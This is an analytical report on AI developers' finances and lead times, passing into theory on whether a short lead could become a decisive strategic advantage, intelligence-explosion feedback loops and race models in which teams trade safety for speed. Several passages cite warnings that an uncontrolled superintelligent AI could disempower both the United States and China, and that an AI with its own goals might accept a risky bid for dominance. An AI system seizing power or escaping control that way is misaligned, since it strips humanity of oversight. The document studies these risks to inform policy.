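Neither company publishes the cost of a single model, but Anthropic's totals allow a rough test of Amodei's account. In the first half of 2026, the company had $10.7 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is more than the $7.3 billion it spent on all compute in 2025, including compute for serving customers. Salaries and other research costs would narrow the difference, but the models on sale in early 2026 were probably profitable as a group.

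The same $10.7 billion exceeded the roughly $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research and development in those six months. In Amodei's terms, *m* had nearly reached *k*, without the slowdown in spending on new models that his example might suggest. The company's compute bill almost quadrupled in a year, but revenue grew fourteenfold.

These totals can hide models that failed, and they describe a company in an exceptionally good half-year. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) examined a single generation at OpenAI and got a less favourable result. It estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue during the roughly four months when GPT-5 was its main model, which left a gross profit of about $3 billion after inference costs. OpenAI had probably spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before launch. At $750 million a month in gross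 profit, it would have needed almost seven months to earn that back.

Epoch relies on press reports and assigns four months of research to GPT-5 alone, although some of that research also benefited later models. Its figures still show how a model with a healthy gross margin can fail to recover its cost if it is sold for only a short time. They also fit the payback example, in which a model that costs $5 billion and brings in $1 billion a month for four months loses money even if nobody matches it.

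Anthropic's models are also replaced quickly. More than 80% of its revenue from July to September 2026 came from model versions it had released in the previous six months. Many customers had switched to these from Anthropic's own older versions, so the figure doesn't show that rivals had made the older ones worthless. Some of the newer versions may also have been modest updates that cost far less than a new model. Even so, the company can't expect one expensive model to support it for years.

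### Paying for the next generation

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

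Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from the same period in 2025. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half.

By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be $67.8 billion. If sales stopped growing, those payments would use up all the revenue before Anthropic paid its staff or sales partners.

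Anthropic has enough money to survive a bad year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised another $81.3 billion when it went public. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that it is already profitable for the purposes that matter most. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used up less than $10 billion.

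That is good evidence that Anthropic's past models were a sound investment, but most of the spending on its future ones is still to come. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. If sales grew by another 47% in one quarter, as they did in the third, Anthropic's annualized revenue would almost match that cost. If growth stopped, revenue would fall about a third short of it, before any other costs.

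Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. But it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the chips. Amodei has said that being wrong by a year about the rate of growth could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

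This makes a lead more valuable than the payback example suggests. In that example, the developer loses at most $2 billion if a rival matches its model too early, because the developer has no other obligations. A developer that has ordered chips years ahead, expecting its models to sell well, can lose much more if one generation sells poorly.

### Do customers stay when a rival catches up?

In the payback example, the developer keeps a quarter of its monthly profit after a rival matches its model. How much a real developer keeps depends on whether its customers switch. The largest public study of switching is *State of AI* (2025), by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens.

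The study grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many were still using it later. Most models lost most of their users quickly, but some had a group of early users who stayed much longer than later arrivals. After five months, about 40% of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using the same model. The study attributes this to these models being the first to do a particular job well enough, so that customers built their software around them and had little reason to switch to a rival that was merely as good.

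If a developer kept 40% of its profit after being matched, the $5 billion model would need a lead of only about ten days. That is optimistic, because customers who stay may demand lower prices, and 60% of even these unusually loyal users had left within five months. Early users may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to being first. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so large companies that buy directly from a developer may stay longer than OpenRouter's users.

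Anthropic's own measure of customer loyalty, net revenue retention, was about 900% in September 2026. The company takes the customers who paid it in the same quarter a year earlier, leaves out individual Claude subscribers, and divides what the group pays now by what it paid then. If ten customers each spent $1 last year, nine left, and the tenth now spends $90, retention is 900%. The figure shows that existing customers as a group spend far more than they did, but it doesn't show how many left or how much they also spend with competitors.

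Large customers can leave without much notice. Anthropic warned that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. Two customers provided almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 its top five accounted for 21%. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of that year. All three also sell competing models, and Anthropic told investors that they can see its prices and could favour their own products.

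Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when its position weakened. Zvi thinks growth slowed partly because customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressive. The change was smaller in dollars. Anthropic added about $6.8 billion in quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

Astra can't explain much of the slowdown, because OpenAI released it only in September. Zvi also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data and a possible seasonal dip, and the chip shortage probably limited sales. Still, Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in a quarter when its models seem to have been weaker than usual relative to their rivals. Evidently, not all customers leave as soon as a competitor catches up.

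### Will open-weight models make AI a commodity?

AI models could become a commodity, a product like wheat or copper that buyers take from whichever supplier is cheapest. If open-weight models become good enough for most work, any company with chips can offer them, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of inference. Developers would then have no gross profit to pay for research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow".

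The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is a fall of 97%, or about sevenfold a year. In July OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

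If prices fell steadily at that rate, the $5 billion model would not earn back its cost. Suppose its developer starts with revenue of $1.25 billion a month and serving costs of $0.25 billion a month, then has to lower the price by about 15% every month to keep the same usage. After ten months, the price no longer covers serving costs, and the model has earned only about $3.8 billion after those costs. If the developer can hold the original price for the first five or six weeks, it just breaks even.

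A real developer could soften this by making the model cheaper to run, or by keeping the price up and accepting fewer customers. But the calculation shows why a developer that stops improving its models can't support itself for long by selling the old ones.

The main reply is that revenue has grown anyway. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter were 12 times those of a year earlier, while open-weight models were improving and getting cheaper. According to Nolan, contract discounts and price cuts on new versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly a tenth of what the company would otherwise have gained. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace.

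Khan may be right about spending, but developers need profit. Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If it cut prices by 90% without making its models cheaper to run, it would receive 10 cents for work that cost 15, and higher usage would increase the loss. Anthropic said that the September price cuts on its newest models preserved its margins because the models had also become more efficient. Prices and costs can therefore fall together, but the reply holds only if they fall by similar proportions.

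Data from Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to different AI models, support both sides. Open-weight models processed 13% of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. But Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Because open-weight models handled more than half of the text, Anthropic handled less than half, so its customers must have paid on average at least nearly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else. Cheap models were taking over much of the work, apparently the tasks for which the best model wasn't worth its price.

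OpenRouter's study also found that, across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. This doesn't isolate the effect of price, since expensive models are usually better, but it suggests that many customers had reasons to pay more, at least in 2025.

The commodity argument largely holds for old models but, so far, not for the newest ones. Developers can charge high prices for what followers can't yet do, while the price of everything else falls fast. An earlier, weaker system is profitable if its developer sells enough of it before followers catch up.

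However, these sales can help followers catch up. OnlyCFO reports that 5 to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from companies that were breaking its rules, and attributes most of this to distillation by competitors. If the $5 billion model stayed unmatched for four months and 6% of its profit came from such customers, they would contribute about $360 million over the year. Each month of lead is worth $750 million, so the developer would have earned more by turning these customers away if what they learned shortened the lead by more than about two weeks.

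## Can a lead of a few months become permanent?

A lead of a few months could become permanent if it helped the leader pull further ahead before followers caught up. That might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, or if the leader's income paid for more chips than its rivals could ever afford. Neither has visibly happened so far. The top model has changed about every seven weeks, and followers still match leading models within months.

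### Comparing the lag with the length of takeoff

The extreme case is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence* he asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human would gain this advantage. To answer, he compared the usual lag between competitors with the length of takeoff.

Suppose the closest follower is six months behind. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the follower has started. If it lasts ten years, the follower starts when the leader is a twentieth of the way through, and several projects will probably go through takeoff at the same time. If it lasts about a year, the result depends on how far ahead the leader is at the halfway point. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, makes the same comparison for AI systems that seek power for themselves.

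Bostrom used twentieth-century races for strategic technologies to gauge the usual lag between competing projects. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and one month after the United States. The United States launched a satellite in January 1958, four months after the Soviet Union. With lags like these, a takeoff of a few days would nearly always leave one project with no close competitor, while a takeoff of several decades almost never would. Recent lags between AI developers, from a few weeks to about nine months, are at the short end of the historical range or below it.

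However, a long lag doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the online reading group mentioned earlier, debated whether it could have. One thought it could have won by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its factories to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third said that a government would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI with different goals might accept it.

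The leader's size also matters. Christiano, who took part in the discussion, considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 10,000 times as productive, equivalent to a budget of $10 trillion, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Developers are much larger now. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so it would need a gain of about 140-fold to reach $10 trillion.

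Another participant objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can seize the right part of it, such as the major armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate the assets of such a dominant company. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

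### Kokotajlo's argument for gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to take over the world. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of such an advantage in that future at 30% or more.

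He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its machinery to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could keep secrets better than an entire economy, and that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research sped up. The leader could also use everyone else's published ideas while hiding its own. It would then have more ideas than any single rival, even if the rest of the world produced more in total.

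The history is the weakest part of this argument. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and sinking an obsolete fleet is much easier than governing the countries that sent it. He also overstated the value of a short lead. In his scenario the leader ends up six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But he assumed progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, so six months would equal 5 to 50 years. A three-month lead would equal 30 years only if progress were 120 times as fast.

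### Why a lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more basic mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a follower that is three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If progress becomes five times as fast and the follower stays three months behind, the gap grows to 17.5 points. GPT-4 and o1, which OpenAI released 21 months apart, differ by about that much.

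But the follower stays three months behind only if it speeds up three months later than the leader. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration came instead from a strong wind that pushed both cars at once, the distance would grow only a little, and at the higher speed the second car would cover it in much less than three seconds.

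Progress such as published research, better chips, and AI tools that any company can buy reaches all AI developers at about the same time. Let *s* be the share of the speed-up that comes instead from methods each developer has to find for itself. The pace rises from 14 to 70 points a year, an increase of 56. The leader gets its own part of that increase, 56*s* points a year, three months before the follower does, which widens the gap from 3.5 to 3.5 + 14*s* points. A follower moving at 70 points a year needs (3.5 + 14*s*) ÷ 70 years to cover that gap.

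| Share of the speed-up each developer must find for itself | Capability gap afterwards | Lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 points | 18 days |
| 10% | 4.9 points | 26 days |
| 30% | 7.7 points | 40 days |
| 50% | 10.5 points | 55 days |
| 100% | 17.5 points | 91 days |

The lag therefore stays at three months only if the leader keeps to itself everything that speeds up its work and the follower gets no faster at copying. Current practice is far from this, since developers sell their best coding models to one another's engineers and followers train on the models' outputs.

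Kokotajlo concluded that "my original argument was wrong," but he may have conceded too much. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered that it might. The capability gap grows in every row of the table except the first. Still, a leader needs time to use that gap to gain power over its rivals. It may have to build weapons, persuade officials or break into computer systems, and some of this takes longer than 26 days however capable its AI is.

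He still thought a single company might achieve a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He offered this as a guess, without a calculation.

### Secrecy, money and coalitions

A developer that keeps its best methods or models secret also has less to spend on chips than a rival that sells them. Kokotajlo answered in 2019 that an AI company could run on investors' money for about five years, citing DeepMind, which was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Anthropic spent more than that every week in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers paid for almost all of it, and few investors could provide that much money for five years.

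A company can avoid part of this problem by selling access to a model while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. The customers' questions and the model's answers can still help rivals, as distillation has shown. A government could fund a secret project with taxes and wouldn't need to sell anything. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company needn't fight a government if it can gain control of one, for instance by using advanced AI to lobby.

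Followers could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because so much AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is true by his definition, but control by a coalition of many companies or countries would be very different from control by one company that was three months ahead.

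### How far could AI research speed itself up?

If the leader's own AI did the research, the leader would depend much less on shared progress, because better AI would produce still better AI inside a single company. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research and development.

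Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. AI could improve the software used to build AI, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. The software loop would probably come first because it needs no factories. It is also the loop a single developer could most easily keep to itself, whereas better chips would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

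Whether the software loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, so that effort rises in step with efficiency, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long, and the loop soon stalls. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

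How far the loop can run matters as much as how fast it starts. Forethought estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, or roughly 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits. Five of those orders of magnitude would come from matching the efficiency of human learning, assuming that the first AI at the level of top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train and a human needs 10²⁴ to learn. The other seven would come from learning more efficiently than a human brain, and Forethought considers that figure very uncertain.

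Suppose *r* is 1.2, the first doubling takes three months, and a follower starts the same process three months after the leader. The leader completes all 40 doublings in about 27 months. By then the follower has completed 18, and its software is about three million times less efficient. If the gains stopped after three orders of magnitude, which Forethought also finds plausible, the follower's software would be only about six times less efficient when the leader reached the limit.

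These figures exaggerate the likely speed. By the end of the longer run, software efficiency doubles every day, while developers now need about three months to train a new frontier model. The formula also leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments.

Even in the extreme case, the follower reaches the same limit three months after the leader. The enormous gap that the loop produces becomes permanent only if the leader uses those three months to stop the follower or secure something the follower can't obtain later. IAPS suggests that a leader could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

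### Is the loop already running?

If AI research were strongly accelerating itself, the frontier should be rising faster and the leader should be staying ahead for longer. Epoch's index shows no clear sign of either. Its largest increases since GPT-4 came in 2024, and companies have continued to overtake one another for the top score since then.

This is good evidence against a powerful loop so far, but it can't rule out a weak one. If AI did a quarter of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would be only a third faster. The frontier would rise by about 19 points a year instead of 14. Over three months, that is a difference of little more than one point, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's rating.

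The effect would become much larger as the human share approached zero. If people still did a tenth of the work, progress could be at most 10 times as fast, and if they did a hundredth, it could be at most 100 times as fast. A developer could therefore automate most of its research without gaining much of a lead, then gain a great deal by automating the last few tasks. It might do this with a model it hadn't released, and the result would appear in the public index only later.

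### RAND's model of economic dominance

A lead might also last for economic reasons, even if the leader can't conquer its rivals. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses the title phrase for a situation in which an early lead keeps growing and the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance. Sytsma's model compares two economies, such as rival countries or blocs, rather than two companies. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task.

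The model tracks the gap between the leader and the follower in three areas: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to close as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. But a gap in one area can also widen the others. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI. More income also pays for more hardware, which allows wider use.

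When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on four rates. Let *a* be the rate at which the quality gap closes by itself and *b* the rate at which the usage gap does. Let *β* be how strongly wider use improves quality, and *ρ* how strongly better quality increases use. The lead grows if

*βρ* > *ab*.

If both gaps would close by 20% a year without feedback, *ab* is 0.04. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the feedback is too weak to sustain the lead, which shrinks by about 10% a year. With both at 0.3, the lead grows by about 10% a year. Sytsma calls this process a development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI that improves itself.

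In this model, a lead grows if the feedback is strong enough and fades if it isn't, whether the head start is three months or two years. A longer head start only makes the eventual gap larger.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can still extend its lead by reinvesting its income in chips and data centres. Suppose that the quality and hardware gaps would both close by 20% a year and that learning from use is as strong as Sytsma allows. The report's formula for economies that invest quickly then implies that the lead grows only if reinvestment exceeds about 3% of national income a year. The lowest level of reinvestment the report considers, 0.3%, is close to the share of world income spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025.

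### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The next table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment | Lead fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20 to 24% |
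| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20 to 22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 20 to 21% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 20 to 22% |

In the remaining simulations, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges, so they aren't probabilities for the real world. The rate at which a quality gap changes by itself was equally likely to be any value from −0.3 to +0.5, where a positive value means that better AI directly speeds up AI progress. About five in eight simulations therefore started with a self-reinforcing lead in AI research, and such a lead always grows in this model.

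Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included self-reinforcing research. The other 82 were about 5% of the roughly 1,500 simulations without it. Almost all of those 82 depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two depended on the development flywheel alone. The report therefore supports the view that a lead can become decisive without an intelligence explosion, but its results suggest that this is uncommon.

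An early lead fades in the model when knowledge spreads quickly, when using AI teaches the leader little that improves it, and when extra income buys little extra hardware. Followers can also try to slow the leader's AI progress and limit its hardware. If they waited until the leader was five times as rich, a strong package of these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing research, but only 12% with it. They would usually have years to respond. According to Sytsma's short essay on the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it.

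The model probably overstates how durable leads are, because its rates stay constant. In practice, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out alliances and other countries, and assumes that developers can control their AI.

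The essay uses DeepSeek to illustrate how a follower can match the leader's models and still have far fewer chips to run them on and fewer businesses that use them. Short lags between models therefore don't prove that an economic lead will fade.

### The case against durable leads

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries shouldn't expect any lead in AI to last. He criticises the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if the extra speed gives the country a lasting advantage. But AI is software and spreads easily, he writes, and the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

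Like the LiveBench percentages, these figures are weak evidence about how long a lead lasts. Chinese models' average lag of seven months, despite export controls and much lower spending, is better support for Abiri's argument. If this pattern continues, a country that drops a safety rule to gain three months will lose the advantage within a year.

However, followers have stayed this close partly by copying released models, while people still did most of the research. Followers would have less to copy if the leader kept its best system inside the company and used it to build the next one. We therefore can't tell from the past record whether a lead would last once a developer had automated its research, the situation that worries Kokotajlo and IAPS.

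Abiri's other objection still applies in that situation. He expects a race without rules to end with countries deploying very powerful systems they can't control. IAPS likewise warns that if the United States failed to control a superintelligent system, the system could disempower both the United States and China. The AI might then hold a permanent lead over both countries.

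## What do economic models of races say about leaders, followers and caution?

Most economic models of races predict that rivals work fastest, and take the greatest risks, when they are close together and the winner gains far more than the runner-up. A clear lead can make a follower give up, which lets the leader slow down. If a disaster would ruin all the competitors, they may restrain each other without a formal agreement, but only when the danger is great and each can see what the others are doing. Several of these models' assumptions fit AI developers poorly.

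### When a small lead makes a follower give up

Much of the theory comes from research on patents, where the first inventor takes the whole reward. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) modeled two firms competing for the same patent. Research costs a fixed amount per month, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research, but not the research of two firms that both continue until one succeeds.

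If one firm starts just a day before the other, the other never starts, even if it would have had almost the same chance of winning. Research loses money at first, when the chance of a discovery is low, and becomes worthwhile only with experience. If both firms carried on, the one with the head start would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. It would never quit after that, so the follower would have to. Both firms can work this out in advance, so the follower does not enter the race.

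Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion about two players racing to a finish line. The winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each has to go.

The argument fails if the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so that a lucky follower can finish the first stage before the leader does. Or the leader may not see the follower's progress for a time, so that the follower can catch up before the leader reacts.

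In one model of hidden progress, a firm can take one research step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Each firm sees its rival's steps only when the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at one step per period. A follower one step behind may keep competing.

Suppose the patent is worth $10 million, one step costs $1 million, and a sprint of two steps at once costs $3 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step while the follower sprints, they tie, and each has an even chance of getting the patent. If both sprint, the leader wins. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its own strategy, the leader takes one step 60% of the time and the follower drops out 60% of the time. Otherwise, they sprint. A sprint costs the follower $3 million and earns it an average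 of $3 million (60% of $5 million), so on average it gains nothing. But because the follower might sprint, the leader can expect only $7 million, instead of the $9 million it would earn alone.

When firms see each other's steps sooner, a smaller lead is enough to make a follower give up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that when research outcomes are uncertain, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

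AI developers do hide their progress, and a new method such as training models to reason can let one of them jump ahead. But a follower in AI has much less reason to give up than one in a patent race. The market supports several developers, followers can copy part of the leader's work, and there is a new record to compete for every few weeks. The model in Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) fits this pattern better because its two firms innovate repeatedly. In that model, a firm invests heavily when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and when it is behind and wants to regain first place, so competition isn't always fiercest when the firms are closest. We therefore can't assume that an AI developer with a comfortable lead will slow down.

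### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds to patent-race models the possibility that the invention itself is dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

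A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It doesn't care which team succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters in the race compared with cutting corners.

Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less likely to be safe. The gain equals the loss when

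*s* = *μ* ÷ 2*e*,

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable one always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win only by choosing a level below 0.4. Winning that way is worth at most 0.4 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, also 0.4. The follower therefore has no reason to compete, but it would have one if the leader were any more careful.

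The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

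Less enmity and a greater weight on capability both lower the risk. Extra teams usually raise it. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows them all. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

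In this model, the race is always at least as safe when teams don't know where they stand as when they do, because they can't tell when cutting corners would decide the race. But the teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond to what they later learn about each other. The model also assumes that a slightly higher score wins everything and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real AI developers release many models, can add safeguards between releases, and can cause harm even from second place.

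The result about leads seems more useful. A leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and most leads between AI developers are short.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled states competing to deploy a dangerous military technology and relaxed the assumption that the best performance always wins. A race is more decisive if a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

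In their model, information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. In the two-team example, with *e* and *μ* at 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn that one is ahead by 0.8, the winner's safety level rises to 0.8, but if the lead is only 0.1, it falls to 0.1. Published test scores might therefore reduce the risk in a race between distant rivals but increase it in one between the leading American companies.

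A follower may also wait. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can use a risky technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. If the rivalry is moderate, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower holds off unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

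### Two firms that share the risk of disaster

In September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. The two firms in its model can change speed at any time and respond to each other, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*.

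Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. If speed is measured per year, one unit of capability is a year's work at full speed. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove this danger until the threshold catches up.

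A firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate

exp(*aA* − *bB*),

where *a* is larger than *b*. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but both firms gain if they advance together. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must be greater than *a* − *b* to keep the total finite.

Suppose *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. Suppose also that the two firms are level, exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold, is constant.

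If both firms pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by *g*(*a* − *b*) = 0.10 a year without risk. If both race, their profits grow by 0.20 a year, but they face the hazard. A hazard of 0.10 a year reduces expected profits as much as lowering their growth rate by 0.10, so both firms do better by pacing themselves when the hazard exceeds 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster each year.

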